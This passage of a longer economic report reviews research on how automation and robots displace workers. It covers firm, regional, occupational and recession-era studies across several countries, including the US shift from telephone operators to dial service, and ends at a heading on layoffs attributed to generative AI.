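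The benchmark varies even more if it includes only mass layoffs. Among the men whom Davis and von Wachter studied, the yearly rate was 1.9 percent in 1980 and 5.0 percent in 1983. In 2012, by the federal count, about 855,000 workers lost their jobs in large layoffs, excluding seasonal ones, and some of those losses were temporary. This was roughly 0.8 percent of private-sector employees, about the same as the Dutch estimate for automation. The claim of "far fewer" therefore depends heavily on which layoffs and which years one compares. The federal count used a different definition, however, so it doesn't show that automation and mass layoffs displace equal numbers.

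### Workers displaced by machines at other firms

The 4 percent may include some workers displaced by automation, because the American survey counts people whose employer abolished their position, and an employer may do that when software takes over the work. Bessen and colleagues also list technological obsolescence among the causes of mass layoffs and closings. A worker laid off by an automating firm could appear in both the 0.77 percent and the 4 percent, so the two figures should not be added.

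Job losses at competitors, such as a printing plant undercut by an automated rival, are a more serious omission. The Dutch method doesn't attribute them to automation, but a displacement survey counts them under bad business conditions. Bessen and colleagues cite a Spanish study that found job gains at firms that adopted robots and job losses at firms that did not.

To reverse the result, automation would have to cause more than about 40 percent of the displacement that people blame on bad business conditions. At that share, 1.6 of the 4 percentage points would count as automation instead, and the two kinds of loss would be equal at about 2.4 percent each. Nothing in these studies suggests a share that high, but they weren't designed to measure it.

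### What it would take for automation to displace 4 percent

The Dutch figures also allow two calculations that the researchers did not make. One is how common automation events would have to become to displace 4 percent of workers a year, if each event had the same effect as before:

4 ÷ 8.6 ≈ 47 percent

Every year, nearly half of all workers would have to be at a firm with an automation event, about five times the actual share. That could happen in a single year if many firms adopted a new technology at once, but it could not continue for long, because an event is defined as a threefold jump from a firm's usual spending. A firm could have such a jump in at most six years of a 17-year period, and only if it spent nothing in most of the others.

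Automation events could instead become more severe. With 9 percent of workers exposed each year, events would have to push out about 44 percent of incumbents within five years to displace 4 percent of the workforce annually. That share is above the usual threshold for a mass layoff.

### How much working time automation costs

The other calculation concerns time. Incumbents spent between 13 and 18 extra days without a job over five years, depending on the version of the study. If 9 percent of workers are at automating firms each year, the average cost across the whole workforce is

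0.09 × 13 ≈ 1.2 days a year, or 0.09 × 18 ≈ 1.6 days a year.

That is roughly 0.3 to 0.4 percent of a 365-day year. The estimate assumes that exposure stays at 9 percent, that newer staff lose as much time as incumbents and that the effect ends after five years. It also assumes that the records are in calendar days. If they are in working days, about 260 a year, the loss is 0.45 to 0.62 percent.

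This is the loss before any offset. If an automating firm or its suppliers later hire people who were out of work, the economy as a whole regains some of the lost time, though the workers who lost it do not. Some of the lost time also would not count as unemployment, because some workers retired early.

The working time lost by the 4 percent whom employers displace because of bad business conditions can be estimated in a similar way. Abbring and colleagues cite earlier research by one of their co-authors, Christopher Ruhm, which found that a permanent layoff in the United States added about eight weeks of unemployment in the year it happened, four weeks in the next year and one week in the fourth year after it. If the two years in between added one to four weeks each, the total is 15 to 21 weeks. For 4 percent of workers, that is between 1.2 and 1.6 percent of working time, about four times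 the loss from automation.

### What a gradual loss adds up to

At a firm with 1,000 incumbents, an automation event displaces about 86 people over five years, or 17 a year. About a dozen such firms displace as many people as the closing of one plant with 1,000 staff. The closing will be in the news, but even managers at an automating firm may mistake 17 extra departures a year for ordinary turnover.

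Seventeen people looking for work over a year should find it more easily than a thousand looking at once. Abbring and colleagues found that Dutch workers returned to work more slowly in towns where more people in their industry were claiming unemployment insurance, possibly because they were competing for the same jobs.

Slow job losses at each firm can still add up to a large total. At 0.77 percent a year, automation would displace more than 7 percent of workers within a decade, if nobody lost a job to it twice. If twice as many firms automated and each shed workers at the same pace as before, the total would double.

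## Studies of robots and other machines in firms elsewhere

Most firm-level research outside the Netherlands concerns industrial robots, the programmable machines that weld, paint, assemble and pack in factories. Firms that buy robots usually end up employing more people than similar firms that do not. This is compatible with the Dutch finding that long-serving workers leave after automation, because a firm can lose some workers and hire others. But jobs can also disappear outside the firm, and a study of its own staff would miss those losses.

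### Three ways a firm's automation can reduce work

Automation can push out a firm's own staff, lead the firm to hire fewer people, or help it take customers from rivals, which then cut jobs. All three can happen at once. For example, an industry might have two firms with 100 workers each, where in a normal year ten people leave each firm and are replaced. One firm installs robots. Fifteen workers leave it instead of ten, and it fills only five of the usual ten vacancies, but its lower costs win orders from its rival, and it hires 12 people to handle them. It ends the year with 102 workers, while the rival ends with 85.

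The industry as a whole has lost 13 jobs, but a researcher who followed the automating firm's existing staff would report that automation displaced five people. One who looked at the firm's headcount would report growth of 2 percent, and one who compared the two firms would find a gap of 17 percent in favour of automation.

### German workers stayed while openings for young people shrank

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues used social security records to follow German workers from 1994 to 2014. They knew how many robots each industry had installed, but not which firms had bought them, so they estimated how exposed each of 402 local areas was to robots from its mix of industries in 1994. A district with many car workers, for example, counted as heavily exposed. Because a boom in German car sales could have raised both robot purchases and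 employment, they predicted exposure from robot purchases by the same industries in seven other European countries.

For each additional robot per 1,000 workers, manufacturing employment in 2014 was 0.47 percent lower than it would otherwise have been. The researchers divided this fall according to where people had been in 1994:

| Manufacturing workers in 2014 | Change for each extra robot per 1,000 workers, as a share of 1994 manufacturing jobs |
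|---|---|
| Already in manufacturing, still at the same plant | +0.17% |
| Already in manufacturing, now at a different plant | −0.25% |
| Had not yet started work in 1994 | −0.25% |
| Came from another sector | −0.05% |
| Came from another region | 0.00% |
| Were temporarily out of work in 1994 | −0.09% |
| Total | −0.47% |

People who had not worked in local manufacturing in 1994 account for 83 percent of the fall, and the largest group of them was young people who had not yet started work. Many began their careers in services instead, where new jobs roughly made up for the lost ones. Existing workers were more likely to stay at their plant, but those who left had more trouble finding another factory job.

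The average area gained 4.6 robots per 1,000 workers, so by this estimate robots reduced its manufacturing employment by about 2.1 percent over 20 years, or 0.1 percent a year. Dauth and colleagues report that robots did not set off mass layoffs in Germany. Their estimate of the total is imprecise, and the total could be zero by the more cautious of their two margins of error.

Plants mostly kept people by giving them different work. About three-quarters of the extra workers who stayed had changed occupation within the plant, and the new occupations tended to be better paid. Trade unions may also have limited job losses. Robots increased the number of workers who stayed at their plant twice as much in regions with many union members as in regions with few, and manufacturing employment fell much less. But these regions may differ in other ways, and the estimates are too imprecise for the difference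 in employment to be certain.

Dutch law also makes dismissal expensive, so job protection cannot be the only reason that existing workers stayed with their employers in Germany but left them in the Netherlands. Age may be part of the explanation. Anyone over 45 in 1994 would have been over 65 by 2014 and probably retired, so the German employment figures are of little use for judging the effect on older workers, who lost most in the Netherlands. Dauth and colleagues' analysis of individual earnings included only people aged 22 to 44 in 1994. Robots hardly changed this group's average earnings, but people who stayed at their plant gained, while those who had to leave it had significant losses.

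Deng, Mueller and colleagues (2023) used records of which German plants had robots. They found no job losses in any age group or occupation after a plant adopted robots, and young workers gained most. Churning, meaning hiring and departures beyond what a change in total staff requires, rose sharply among low-skilled workers. The gains for young workers seem to conflict with the shortage of openings for young people, but both could be true if the missing openings were mostly at plants without robots.

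### Robot buyers in France and Spain grew while their competitors shrank

In *Competing with Robots*, Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020) combined a government survey, robot suppliers' client lists, customs records and tax files to find out which French manufacturers had bought robots between 2010 and 2015. The 598 buyers they identified made up 1 percent of the 55,390 firms studied and had 20 percent of the jobs.

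Total hours worked grew by 10.9 percent more at robot buyers than at similar firms in the same industry and area. Production workers' share of employment at robot buyers fell by 1.6 percentage points relative to other firms. Because that fall was small compared with the growth in hours, robot buyers probably gained production jobs too, unless production workers had been less than about a sixth of their staff.

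The 10.9 percent figure gives a firm of 20 people the same weight as one of 2,000. When the researchers weighted firms by size, the gain was 5.4 percent.

They then looked at competitors. Some firms sell more of their output than others in markets where robot buyers have a large share, even if their main business is the same. For every 10 percentage points of competitors' sales that came from robot buyers, a firm's employment fell by 2.5 percent. For French manufacturing as a whole, the effect on employment was

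0.7 − 3.9 = −3.2 percent,

where 0.7 is the gain at robot buyers and 3.9 is the loss through competition.

The loss through competition averages about 0.8 percent of manufacturing jobs a year over five years. In the Dutch estimate, automation displaced almost the same share of workers from their own firms, 0.77 percent a year. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the margin of error around the French figure runs from roughly 0.1 to 1.4 percent a year. The two figures also measure different things, since a competitor can reduce its hours by hiring less, without displacing anyone. Still, the French result suggests that losses at competitors are more than a minor addition to the effects at automating firms.

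The French sample includes only firms that were active throughout the five years. Including competitors that closed would make the estimated loss larger. The calculation also leaves out jobs that cheaper manufactured goods may have created in other industries, which would offset some of the loss.

In *Robots and Firms*, Koch, Manuylov and Smolka (2020) found much the same pattern in Spain over a longer period. They used a survey that asked about 1,900 manufacturers each year from 1990 to 2016 whether they used robots. They compared adopters with other firms before and after adoption, giving more weight to those that had resembled the adopters beforehand. Within four years, robots raised output by 20 to 25 percent and employment by about 10 percent. They found no job losses at adopting firms for any type of worker, including the low-skilled.

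They estimated that firms without robots lost 10 percent of their jobs once robot users made half of their industry's sales. If the loss is proportional, that is 2 percent for every 10 percentage points of sales, close to the French figure. Firms without robots were also more likely to close as robots spread through their industry. When one closed, all its workers lost their jobs at once, even if the firms that had bought robots dismissed nobody.

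In the Netherlands, too, firms that bought robots expanded employment, by 4 percent, while their competitors cut it. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) found this in *Robots and Workers*, using data from 2009 to 2020.

### Growing firms still needed fewer of some workers

*Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum, 2021) matched 454 Danish manufacturers that imported robots with firms in the same industry that had similar sales and spent a similar share of their wage bill on production-line staff over the previous three years. Adopters spent an average of about $600,000 on robots, and 70 percent bought them in only one year, much like the bursts of automation spending in the Netherlands. Around the time of adoption, sales rose by 20 percent and the total wage bill by 8 percent. But the wage bill for production workers such as welders and assemblers fell by about 20 percent, while that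 for engineers, researchers and skilled technicians rose by about 30 percent.

A firm can evidently cut one group of workers severely while its total payroll grows. Humlum describes the firms as laying off production workers, although the wage bill for those workers would also fall if the firms stopped replacing people who left.

He also built an economic model to estimate how robots had affected workers across Denmark, including those at firms without robots. In the model, robots lowered the real wages of production workers in manufacturing by 5.4 percent and raised average real wages by 0.8 percent. Older production workers lost the most, as in the Netherlands, because younger ones had more time to benefit from changing occupation. If nobody had been able to change occupation, production workers would have lost eight times as much. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how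 easily people change occupation, so they are less certain than the comparison of wage bills.

Canadian data show departures and hires separately. In *The Robot Revolution*, Dixon, Hong and Wu (2021) used import records to identify firms that use robots. Statistics Canada counts 3,085 importers of robot hardware, but only a little over half seem to use it in production, so the researchers excluded industries that mainly resell or lease robots. A version for the statistics agency, *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (Dixon, 2020), covers 168,729 firms. A doubling of a firm's robot stock was associated with about 1 percent more staff.

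A separate survey of 3,981 workplaces recorded hires and departures between 2001 and 2006. Among non-managers, both rose with robot investment, and hires rose slightly more, so the extra departures would not be visible from the growth in staff alone. Workplaces with more robots also hired fewer managers and lost more of them. Having twice as many robots was associated with having about 5 percent fewer managers. Dixon suggests that robots made production more consistent and left less work to supervise. Jobs requiring a trade or vocational qualification declined, while jobs requiring less education and jobs requiring a degree both increased.

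*Automation Firm Size and Skill Groups*, by Julian Tiedtke, studies firms in Portugal that suddenly imported much more automation equipment than usual. Afterwards, small firms added jobs and larger ones lost them, across many industries and types of equipment. The result for large firms fits the Dutch finding that departures rose most at the largest employers. But automation favoured less educated workers in routine manual jobs over scientists and engineers, the reverse of the Danish result.

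Acemoglu and colleagues' article on Dutch robots cites French and Finnish research in which investment in equipment in general, including machines that automate nothing, did not harm less skilled workers. It is therefore unsafe to predict from the word "automation" alone which workers will lose. Robots mostly reduced the need for welders and assemblers in Denmark and for supervisors and tradespeople in Canada. Some of this variation probably comes from what the machines did, and some may come from how researchers grouped workers.

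### Which losses each method can detect

The Canadian workplace survey counted both departures and hires at the firms that automated, but it did not measure losses at competitors. None of the studies in this table measured all three directly:

| Country and type of automation | Own staff leave | Firm hires fewer people | Rivals cut jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, all automation spending | Yes | No | No |
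| Germany, robots by region | Partly, by comparing 1994 with 2014 | Yes, but not firm by firm | Yes, but not separately from robot users |
| France, robots | Only in total hours | Only in total hours | Yes, at firms that survived |
| Spain, robots | Only in staff totals | Only in staff totals | Yes, including more closures |
| Denmark, robots | Only in wage bills | Only in wage bills | Only through the economic model |
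| Canada, robots | Yes | Yes | No |

Comparing firms within an industry can also count the same jobs twice. If a robot buyer grows from 100 workers to 105 by taking business from a rival that shrinks from 100 to 95, the gap between them is ten jobs, although the industry has gained none. This may have affected the French results, in which the estimated job gain at robot buyers fell from 5.4 to 3.5 percent when Acemoglu and colleagues allowed for competitors' losses. The smaller gain could be due to chance.

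In their guide for policymakers, Bessen and colleagues listed studies that found employment gains at Canadian and Spanish firms that adopted robots, but also a study that found a loss in US regions. Both results can be correct, because a region includes competitors and jobseekers as well as the firms that adopt robots.

### Why comparisons flatter automation

Firms that automate differ from other firms even before they do so. In the year before adoption, a typical Danish robot buyer had about 58 workers, compared with about 11 at a randomly chosen firm in the same industry. In France, 13 percent of the firms in the top 1 percent of their industry by sales bought robots, while hardly any in the bottom fifth did. Spanish adopters were already more productive and more likely to export. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) finds that firms that were early to adopt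 an AI coding assistant had also been hiring more people beforehand.

Large firms can afford the fixed cost of robots and spread it over more output. Researchers can correct for size by comparing firms that are equally large. It is much harder to correct for a firm's plans. Humlum points out that firms tend to buy robots when they expect high demand for their products, and this expectation would have led many of them to hire anyway. A simple comparison therefore measures

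gap in job growth = effect of automation + difference in growth that would have occurred anyway.

Suppose a firm that adopts robots grows by 10 percent but would have grown by 15 percent without them. If another firm has no robots and does not grow at all, comparing the two firms would suggest that robots raised growth by 10 percentage points, when they actually reduced it by 5.

Spanish data show how large the uncorrected gap can be. Firms that adopted robots between 1990 and 1998 employed over 50 percent more people by 2016 than in 1998, while firms that never adopted them employed over 20 percent fewer. After Koch and colleagues adjusted for earlier differences, the gain from robots was about 10 percent. (The adjusted figure covers only four years, so not all of the difference comes from the adjustment.)

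Comparing firms that automate in different years, as the Dutch study does, reduces the bias that comes from differences between adopters and other firms. This method often gives results less favourable to automation. Growth at Dutch firms, for example, slowed around the time they automated. Bessen and colleagues also cite research on France by Alessandra Bonfiglioli and co-authors, who found that employment fell at robot importers when they used the timing of adoption, or differences in how heavily firms invested, instead of comparing adopters with other firms. Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, found that employment rose at French firms that adopted robots.

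Firms choose when to automate, so comparing staff numbers before and after a robot purchase cannot fully isolate the effect of the robots. At Canadian firms that bought robots, staff numbers were flat for the five years before the purchase, rose by 10 percent in the year of the purchase and were 14 percent above their earlier level five years later. Robots are unlikely to have created so many jobs within months. Some of these firms were probably opening a new production line and bought robots for it, in which case the expansion explains both the hiring and the robot purchases.

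Dixon and colleagues tried to remove this problem with an instrument, something that makes firms more likely to buy robots but should not otherwise affect their staff numbers. Their instrument combined the falling price of robots with the share of each industry's workers who in 1995 had jobs that needed skilled hands but little verbal ability. Robots can do more of the work in industries where that share is high, so firms there should respond most to the falling price. The estimated effect on employment was still positive and no smaller than before. This is better evidence than the jump in staff numbers, but it holds only if nothing else made firms in those industries grow faster as robots became cheaper.

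Selection affects estimates for workers as well as firms. In the Dutch robot data, wages of workers whose tasks robots could do were 5.4 percent lower after adoption than those of similar workers elsewhere. When Acemoglu and colleagues compared the same individuals over time, they found a loss of about 1 percent. Most of the 5.4 percent gap came from differences between the people the firms employed.

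## Occupations, regions and recessions: losses that firm studies can miss

Studies that compare automating firms with other firms miss any job losses that both groups suffer, such as those from a general fall in demand for typists. An average over many firms can also hide the few cases in which machines take over a job very quickly. Researchers have looked for these losses by studying occupations, towns and recessions instead of firms.

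### How US cities replaced their telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, telephone operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard at the local exchange. Their work grew faster than the network, because an exchange with 10,000 subscribers had about 50 million possible pairs of callers. By 1920 the telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and about half its staff were operators. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, put operators at about 2 percent of all working women. The share was 4 percent among young, white, American-born working women, the group AT&T mostly recruited from.

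Mechanical switching let callers dial without an operator. Inventors had developed it by the 1890s, but AT&T did not start recommending it to its regional companies until 1917. As Feigenbaum and Gross explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, almost everything else the company did depended on the operators, and at first the machines were profitable only in larger markets. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of AT&T's system in 1930 and 60 percent in 1940, and the company did not finish the conversion until 1978.

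In any one city, however, the change was abrupt. Engineers prepared for two or three years, then took a few minutes to cut the wires to the switchboard and connect them to the new equipment. Cities with up to 100,000 people usually changed all at once. AT&T had expected to need up to 80 percent fewer operators in large cities, with the remaining operators handling long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies.

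Feigenbaum and Gross dated these cutovers from company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Of 2,846 smaller cities, 261 had a cutover by 1940, and the researchers used census records to compare them with cities that had not had one. Larger cities tended to go first, but local managers set the dates, and similar cities could be years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, cut over in December 1924, while Lowell, ten miles away, did so in March 1939. After a cutover, the number of operators aged 16 to 25 immediately fell by 50 to 80 percent.

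Many of these losses don't show up in national totals because telephone traffic was growing so fast. The telephone industry had about 135,000 operators in 1920 and 182,000 in 1930, when almost a third of AT&T's telephones already had dials. The number fell to about 153,000 by 1940, then rose again. ETHW's *Telephone Operators*, an article on an engineering history website, puts the peak at more than 350,000 at AT&T in the late 1940s. A study of AT&T as a single automating firm would have shown a 60-year change, with far more operators halfway through than at the start.

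### What happened to the operators

High turnover could have reduced the number of layoffs. Internal memos at AT&T describe up to 40 percent of operators leaving each year. At that rate, an exchange that stopped hiring would have 22 of every 100 operators left after three years, which is close to the reduction that AT&T expected from the machines. But a manual exchange needed a full staff until the cutover, so the company could not let the staff shrink in advance unless it found temporary replacements.

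In 1933 the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor reported on 78 telephone operators in two cities who had lost their jobs. A year later, 18 were working for the telephone company again and 33 had found work in other industries, mostly in shops, in offices or on private switchboards. Many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

Feigenbaum and Gross followed a much larger group. Women were hard to trace between censuses because most changed their names when they married, so they used family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch. They found about 27,500 operators again ten years later and compared them with working women of similar age and family circumstances from the same neighbourhoods, in cities with and without a cutover.

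| Outcome ten years later | Effect of a cutover on all operators | Effect on operators aged 26 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Still an operator in the telephone industry | −8 to −9 points | −12 to −14 points |
| In another job in the telephone industry | +1 point | About +2 points |
| Working at all | About −4 points | About −7 points |
| In a lower-paid occupation than before, if still working | About +10 points | +6 to +9 points |

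The effects are in percentage points, and the ranges come from two versions of the calculation. They look small next to a loss of 50 to 80 percent of young operators' jobs because most operators would have left within ten years anyway. The cutovers displaced about a third of the operators who would have stayed. Among women aged 26 or over, more than half of those displaced were no longer working at all. As in the Dutch study of automating firms, older workers lost the most.

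The former operators who still had jobs worked in occupations that paid about 5 percent less than those they would otherwise have been in. This figure is based on the typical pay of each occupation, because the census did not ask about wages until 1940, so it does not capture the losses of women who moved to worse-paid jobs in the same occupation.

### What happened to the next generation of young women

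Many more young women missed the chance to become telephone operators than lost a job as one, because the companies needed few new recruits after an exchange switched to dial service. Before the switch, an exchange with 40 percent annual turnover had to hire 40 women a year to keep 100 operators, or 400 over a decade. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about 14 percent of white, American-born women born around 1900 worked as operators at some point.

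The share of young women with jobs nevertheless did not fall. Among those aged 16 to 25 who worked, the mix of occupations changed as follows:

| Occupation | Change in share of working young women |
|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.51 points |
| Restaurant workers | +0.81 points |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.52 points |
| Beauty parlour workers | +0.12 points |
| Office machine operators | +0.05 points |
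| Sales clerks | +0.08 points (could be chance) |
| Other office clerks | −0.26 points (could be chance) |

Some of these shares would have risen even if nobody had found other work, because the total would have included fewer operators. But the restaurant share would then have grown by only about 0.06 points and the secretarial share by 0.18. Women in their early twenties often became secretaries, at similar pay. Teenagers more often went to work in restaurants, and the typical pay of the occupations open to working women aged 16 to 20 fell by about 2 percent.

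Most of the extra secretarial jobs were in local industries that had not employed such workers before. Feigenbaum and Gross think employers created new jobs for young women once the exchanges stopped hiring them. A doctor, for example, might have wanted a stenographer for years but been unable to compete with the telephone company for staff. They found no sign that other groups of workers had been pushed out, or that wages had fallen, although their wage data could not rule out a change of 10 percent in either direction.

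The employment estimate is also imprecise. Cutovers removed operator jobs equal to 0.66 percent of all young women in the group. The estimated change in the share with any job was close to zero, with a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points either way, so a loss as large as the cut in operator jobs is unlikely but possible.

### Robots and jobs in US local areas

The best-known American evidence of regional losses concerns industrial robots. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) studied commuting zones (areas where people both live and work) from 1990 to 2007. They measured each area's exposure to robots using its mix of industries and the spread of robots through each industry nationally. Researchers later used a similar method for Germany.

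*Robots and Jobs* estimates that each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowers the share of the population with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2017 working paper had given ranges of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points for employment and 0.25 to 0.5 percent for wages.

These results are easier to picture as jobs per robot. If 60 percent of people work, 1,000 workers belong to a population of about 1,667, and the published estimate implies a loss of

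1,667 × 0.002 ≈ 3.3 jobs per robot.

The top of the earlier range works out to 5.7 jobs per robot, close to the 5.6 that a summary of the working paper reports for local areas.

The total job loss was small because the United States added only about one robot per 1,000 workers between 1993 and 2007. The published estimate is that these robots eliminated about a third of one percent of all jobs over those 14 years. But the losses were concentrated. If the effect grows in proportion, a car-making town that gained five robots per 1,000 workers would have lost one percentage point of employment and about 2 percent of wages. A study of the firms that bought the robots would miss many of these losses, such as those at a local supplier or a shop near the plant.

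The main criticism is that differences between areas do not add up to a national total. *Robots and jobs*, a summary published by the Washington International Trade Association, describes two opposing effects in the researchers' model. Robots displace workers, but they also raise productivity, which creates demand for labour across the economy. If robots make cars cheaper, buyers everywhere have more money for other things. The resulting jobs appear in areas with and without robots, so comparing areas largely misses them. Acemoglu and Restrepo used their model to allow for trade between areas, so their national figure depends on the model's assumptions.

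Another objection is that the result may reflect other troubles in the car industry, which used more robots than any other. The most exposed areas were often those that made cars, so anything else that hurt American carmakers in those years could look like an effect of robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the exposed areas had not followed a different path before 1990, and that the effect was distinct from those of imports from China and Mexico, offshoring and other computer equipment. These checks make the result more credible, though comparing trends before 1990 cannot rule out a problem that started later.

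In the German study, new service jobs roughly made up for the lost factory jobs, which is another reason not to generalise. Acemoglu and Restrepo provide good evidence that robots reduced employment in exposed parts of the United States, but weaker evidence for the country as a whole. Brookings also expects future automation to cause the most disruption in smaller cities and the states of the American interior, but this is a projection of exposure.

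### Swedish workers in declining occupations

Some occupations shrink in every region and at every kind of firm. In *Individual consequences of occupational decline* (2023), Edin, Evans and colleagues followed Swedish workers from 1986 to 2013 and found that people whose occupation declined lost at most 2 to 5 percent of their total earnings over those years.

The researchers identified declining occupations using handbooks in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics describes hundreds of occupations. They counted an occupation as declining if its US employment had fallen by more than 25 percent since the mid-1980s. They then matched these occupations to detailed Swedish census codes and found that 13 percent of Swedish employees in 1985 worked in occupations that later declined, such as typist, machine fitter and office telephone operator. The American data had finer categories and kept the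 measure of decline separate from the Swedish earnings that the researchers wanted to explain.

The main sample contained about 877,000 people aged 25 to 36 in 1985. In a 2022 version of the study, Edin and colleagues compared workers of the same sex, age, education, county and earlier pay. Those in declining occupations lost about 5 percent of their earnings and about six months of employment over 28 years. When the researchers compared workers who were also in similar occupations and industries, the losses fell to about 2 percent and two months. The earnings losses ranged from roughly one to two years' pay at the 1985 level.

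Workers in the bottom third of their occupation's pay scale did much worse. They lost 8 to 11 percent of their earnings and more than a year of employment, and spent about 63 more days registered as unemployed. Their earnings loss is not far below the 12 percent that Davis and von Wachter found for American men displaced in mass layoffs, even though the Swedish figure includes people who never lost a job. (The American figure gives less weight to later years, so the two are only roughly comparable.)

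Many workers limited their losses by changing occupations. Only 29 percent of the whole sample were still in their 1985 occupation in 2013, and the share was lower in declining occupations. Unemployment accounted for about a third of the lost working time and retraining for just under a tenth. Somewhat older workers, aged 37 to 48 in 1985, retired slightly earlier.

Edin and colleagues found similar results when they compared people who had worked for the same firm in 1985, so the losses did not come simply from working for a weak employer. A comparison between automating firms and other firms could miss such losses.

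The true losses could be larger or smaller than these estimates. Workers in other occupations probably gained from new technology, which would make the gap between the groups larger than the actual loss. But if typists move into secretarial work and hold down pay there, the comparison group loses too, and the gap understates the loss. Leaving out broad occupations that contained both declining and stable jobs raised the estimated loss slightly, to between 3 and 6 percent of earnings. Not every decline was due to machines, but those linked to new technology had similar effects.

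Edin and colleagues note that the average loss is smaller than most studies find after mass layoffs, probably because employers could adjust through retirements and reduced hiring. They warn that faster change could cause larger losses. Sweden's heavy spending on helping people find new work may also have limited the losses, but an earlier version of the study found similarly modest average losses in the United States, though the estimates were less precise.

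### Routine jobs and recessions

Even in Sweden, yearly losses in declining occupations were larger during the recessions of the early 1990s and late 2000s.

In the United States, researchers have looked mainly at routine jobs, which consist largely of tasks with fixed steps, such as processing forms or working on an assembly line. In *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020), Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that almost all the fall in routine employment since the 1980s took place during downturns, and that the jobs did not return when output recovered. They argue that this explains why total employment was so slow to recover after the recessions of 1991, 2001 and 2009.

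Firms have good reasons to reorganise in a recession. Installing a new system disrupts production, which costs less when orders are low, and managers can justify layoffs more easily. But the timing does not prove that machines caused the job losses. Factories have long cut jobs in recessions, and other changes, such as competition from Chinese imports after 2001, may have stopped some of those jobs from coming back.

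Job advertisements provide more direct evidence. In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?* (2018), Brad Hershbein and Lisa Kahn compared US cities hit hard by the 2007–2009 recession with cities that suffered less. Employers in the hard-hit cities raised their requirements for education, experience and skills more than employers in the other cities did, and the difference lasted until at least the end of 2015. The increases tended to go with higher investment in equipment.

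Employers can be choosy when many people are looking for work, but they should become less choosy as applicants become scarce. If job requirements stay high for years, a lasting change in the work is a better explanation. This fits Braxton and Taska's finding that many people who lose their jobs lack the skills their old occupation now requires.

The history of telephone operators suggests that recessions may make automation more harmful mainly by removing the other jobs that displaced workers would have taken, even if firms install no more machines than usual. In cities where the first years of the Great Depression were most severe, employment among young women did fall after a cutover to dial service. But AT&T cut investment during the slump rather than automating faster, and the spread of dial telephones slowed in the late 1930s.

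### Evidence from other countries

If technology alone caused slow recoveries in employment, other rich countries should have had them too, because they adopted much the same machines. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels tested this in *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* (2017), using data on 28 industries in 17 countries that covered 71 recessions between 1970 and 2011.

Graetz and Michaels concluded that technology was not causing jobless recoveries in developed countries outside the United States. Output in those countries had recovered more slowly after recent recessions than after earlier ones, but employment had not. Jobs also had not recovered more slowly than before in industries with many routine tasks or more exposure to robots, or for workers with mid-level skills.

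This is strong evidence against a general rule that automation makes employment slow to recover from recessions. It does not refute the American findings, because the same technology could affect employment differently in the US and Europe. US employers can dismiss workers more easily than many European ones, and some European governments pay firms to keep staff on shorter hours. The evidence is also compatible with the larger losses in Swedish recessions, since total employment can recover at its usual speed while people in declining occupations do badly.

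### Goldman Sachs's estimate of 9 percent

The share of Americans in routine jobs dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover. Economists at Goldman Sachs expect AI to follow this pattern. In October 2026 the bank's Joseph Briggs estimated that the transition to AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers. According to Lichtenberg, Briggs found that automation causes limited disruption when the economy is healthy but that the disruption "accelerates during cyclical slowdowns".

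The 9 percent is an upper estimate of gross displacement, not a forecast of the unemployment rate. Applied to about 164 million employed Americans, it comes to 14.8 million people. Its effect on unemployment would depend heavily on timing, as two invented cases show:

| | Spread evenly over ten years | Half of it in a two-year recession |
|---|---|---|
| Workers displaced per year | 1.5 million | 3.7 million in each recession year |
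| Average search for a new job | 3 months | 6 months |
| Extra unemployed people at any moment | About 370,000 | About 1.8 million |
| Share of the labour force | 0.2 percent | 1.1 percent |

AI would add about five times as much to unemployment in the recession, although it would displace the same number of workers in total. Both cases are far from mass unemployment, but the recession itself would put many other people out of work.

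Goldman Sachs forecasts growth of 2.4 percent in 2027 and no recession, so it does not expect the historical argument to be tested soon. That argument rests on only a few recessions, which had very different causes. Generative AI can also do some work that was never routine, such as drafting reports, and employers may not cut those jobs on the same schedule as routine ones.

### Automation layoffs that look like recession layoffs

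If firms delay job cuts until a recession, gradual automation can lead to sudden mass layoffs. Suppose a firm with 100 clerks installs software that allows 70 people to do the work. Orders are growing, so managers keep everyone. Three years later, a recession reduces orders and the firm lays off 30 clerks. When orders recover, it hires nobody back because the software has made those jobs unnecessary.

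The employer could truthfully blame a lack of orders. The federal survey that ran until 2013 would have recorded the cause as business demand, if enough workers were laid off to qualify. Researchers who use the 30 percent threshold would call it a mass layoff. Davis and von Wachter counted only firms that did not soon return to their old size, and firms that no longer need their former staff are especially likely to meet that condition.

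An event study like the Dutch one would find no extra departures for three years after the firm bought the software. Because it follows workers for five years, it could still detect the layoffs, but only if firms that had not yet automated cut fewer jobs in the same recession. If the recession came in the seventh year, the study would miss the layoffs.

Nobody has measured how many recession layoffs are of this kind, but the number would not have to be large to matter. The share of American men in Davis and von Wachter's study who lost a job in a mass layoff was about 3 percentage points higher in 1983 than in 1980. If machines had already made a quarter of the additional jobs lost unnecessary, automation would account for the displacement of about 0.8 percent of these men in 1983. That is as much as the Dutch researchers attributed to automation in a typical year, but all of it would have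 been recorded as a result of the recession.

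## Generative AI: announced layoffs, hiring and payroll records

US companies attributed about 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or roughly 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or discharge about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month. The evidence that AI affects hiring is stronger. Firms that adopted an AI coding assistant hired fewer junior programmers but did not lose more of their existing staff. Employment has also weakened among young Americans in work that AI could do, though economists disagree about how much of this AI caused.

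### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

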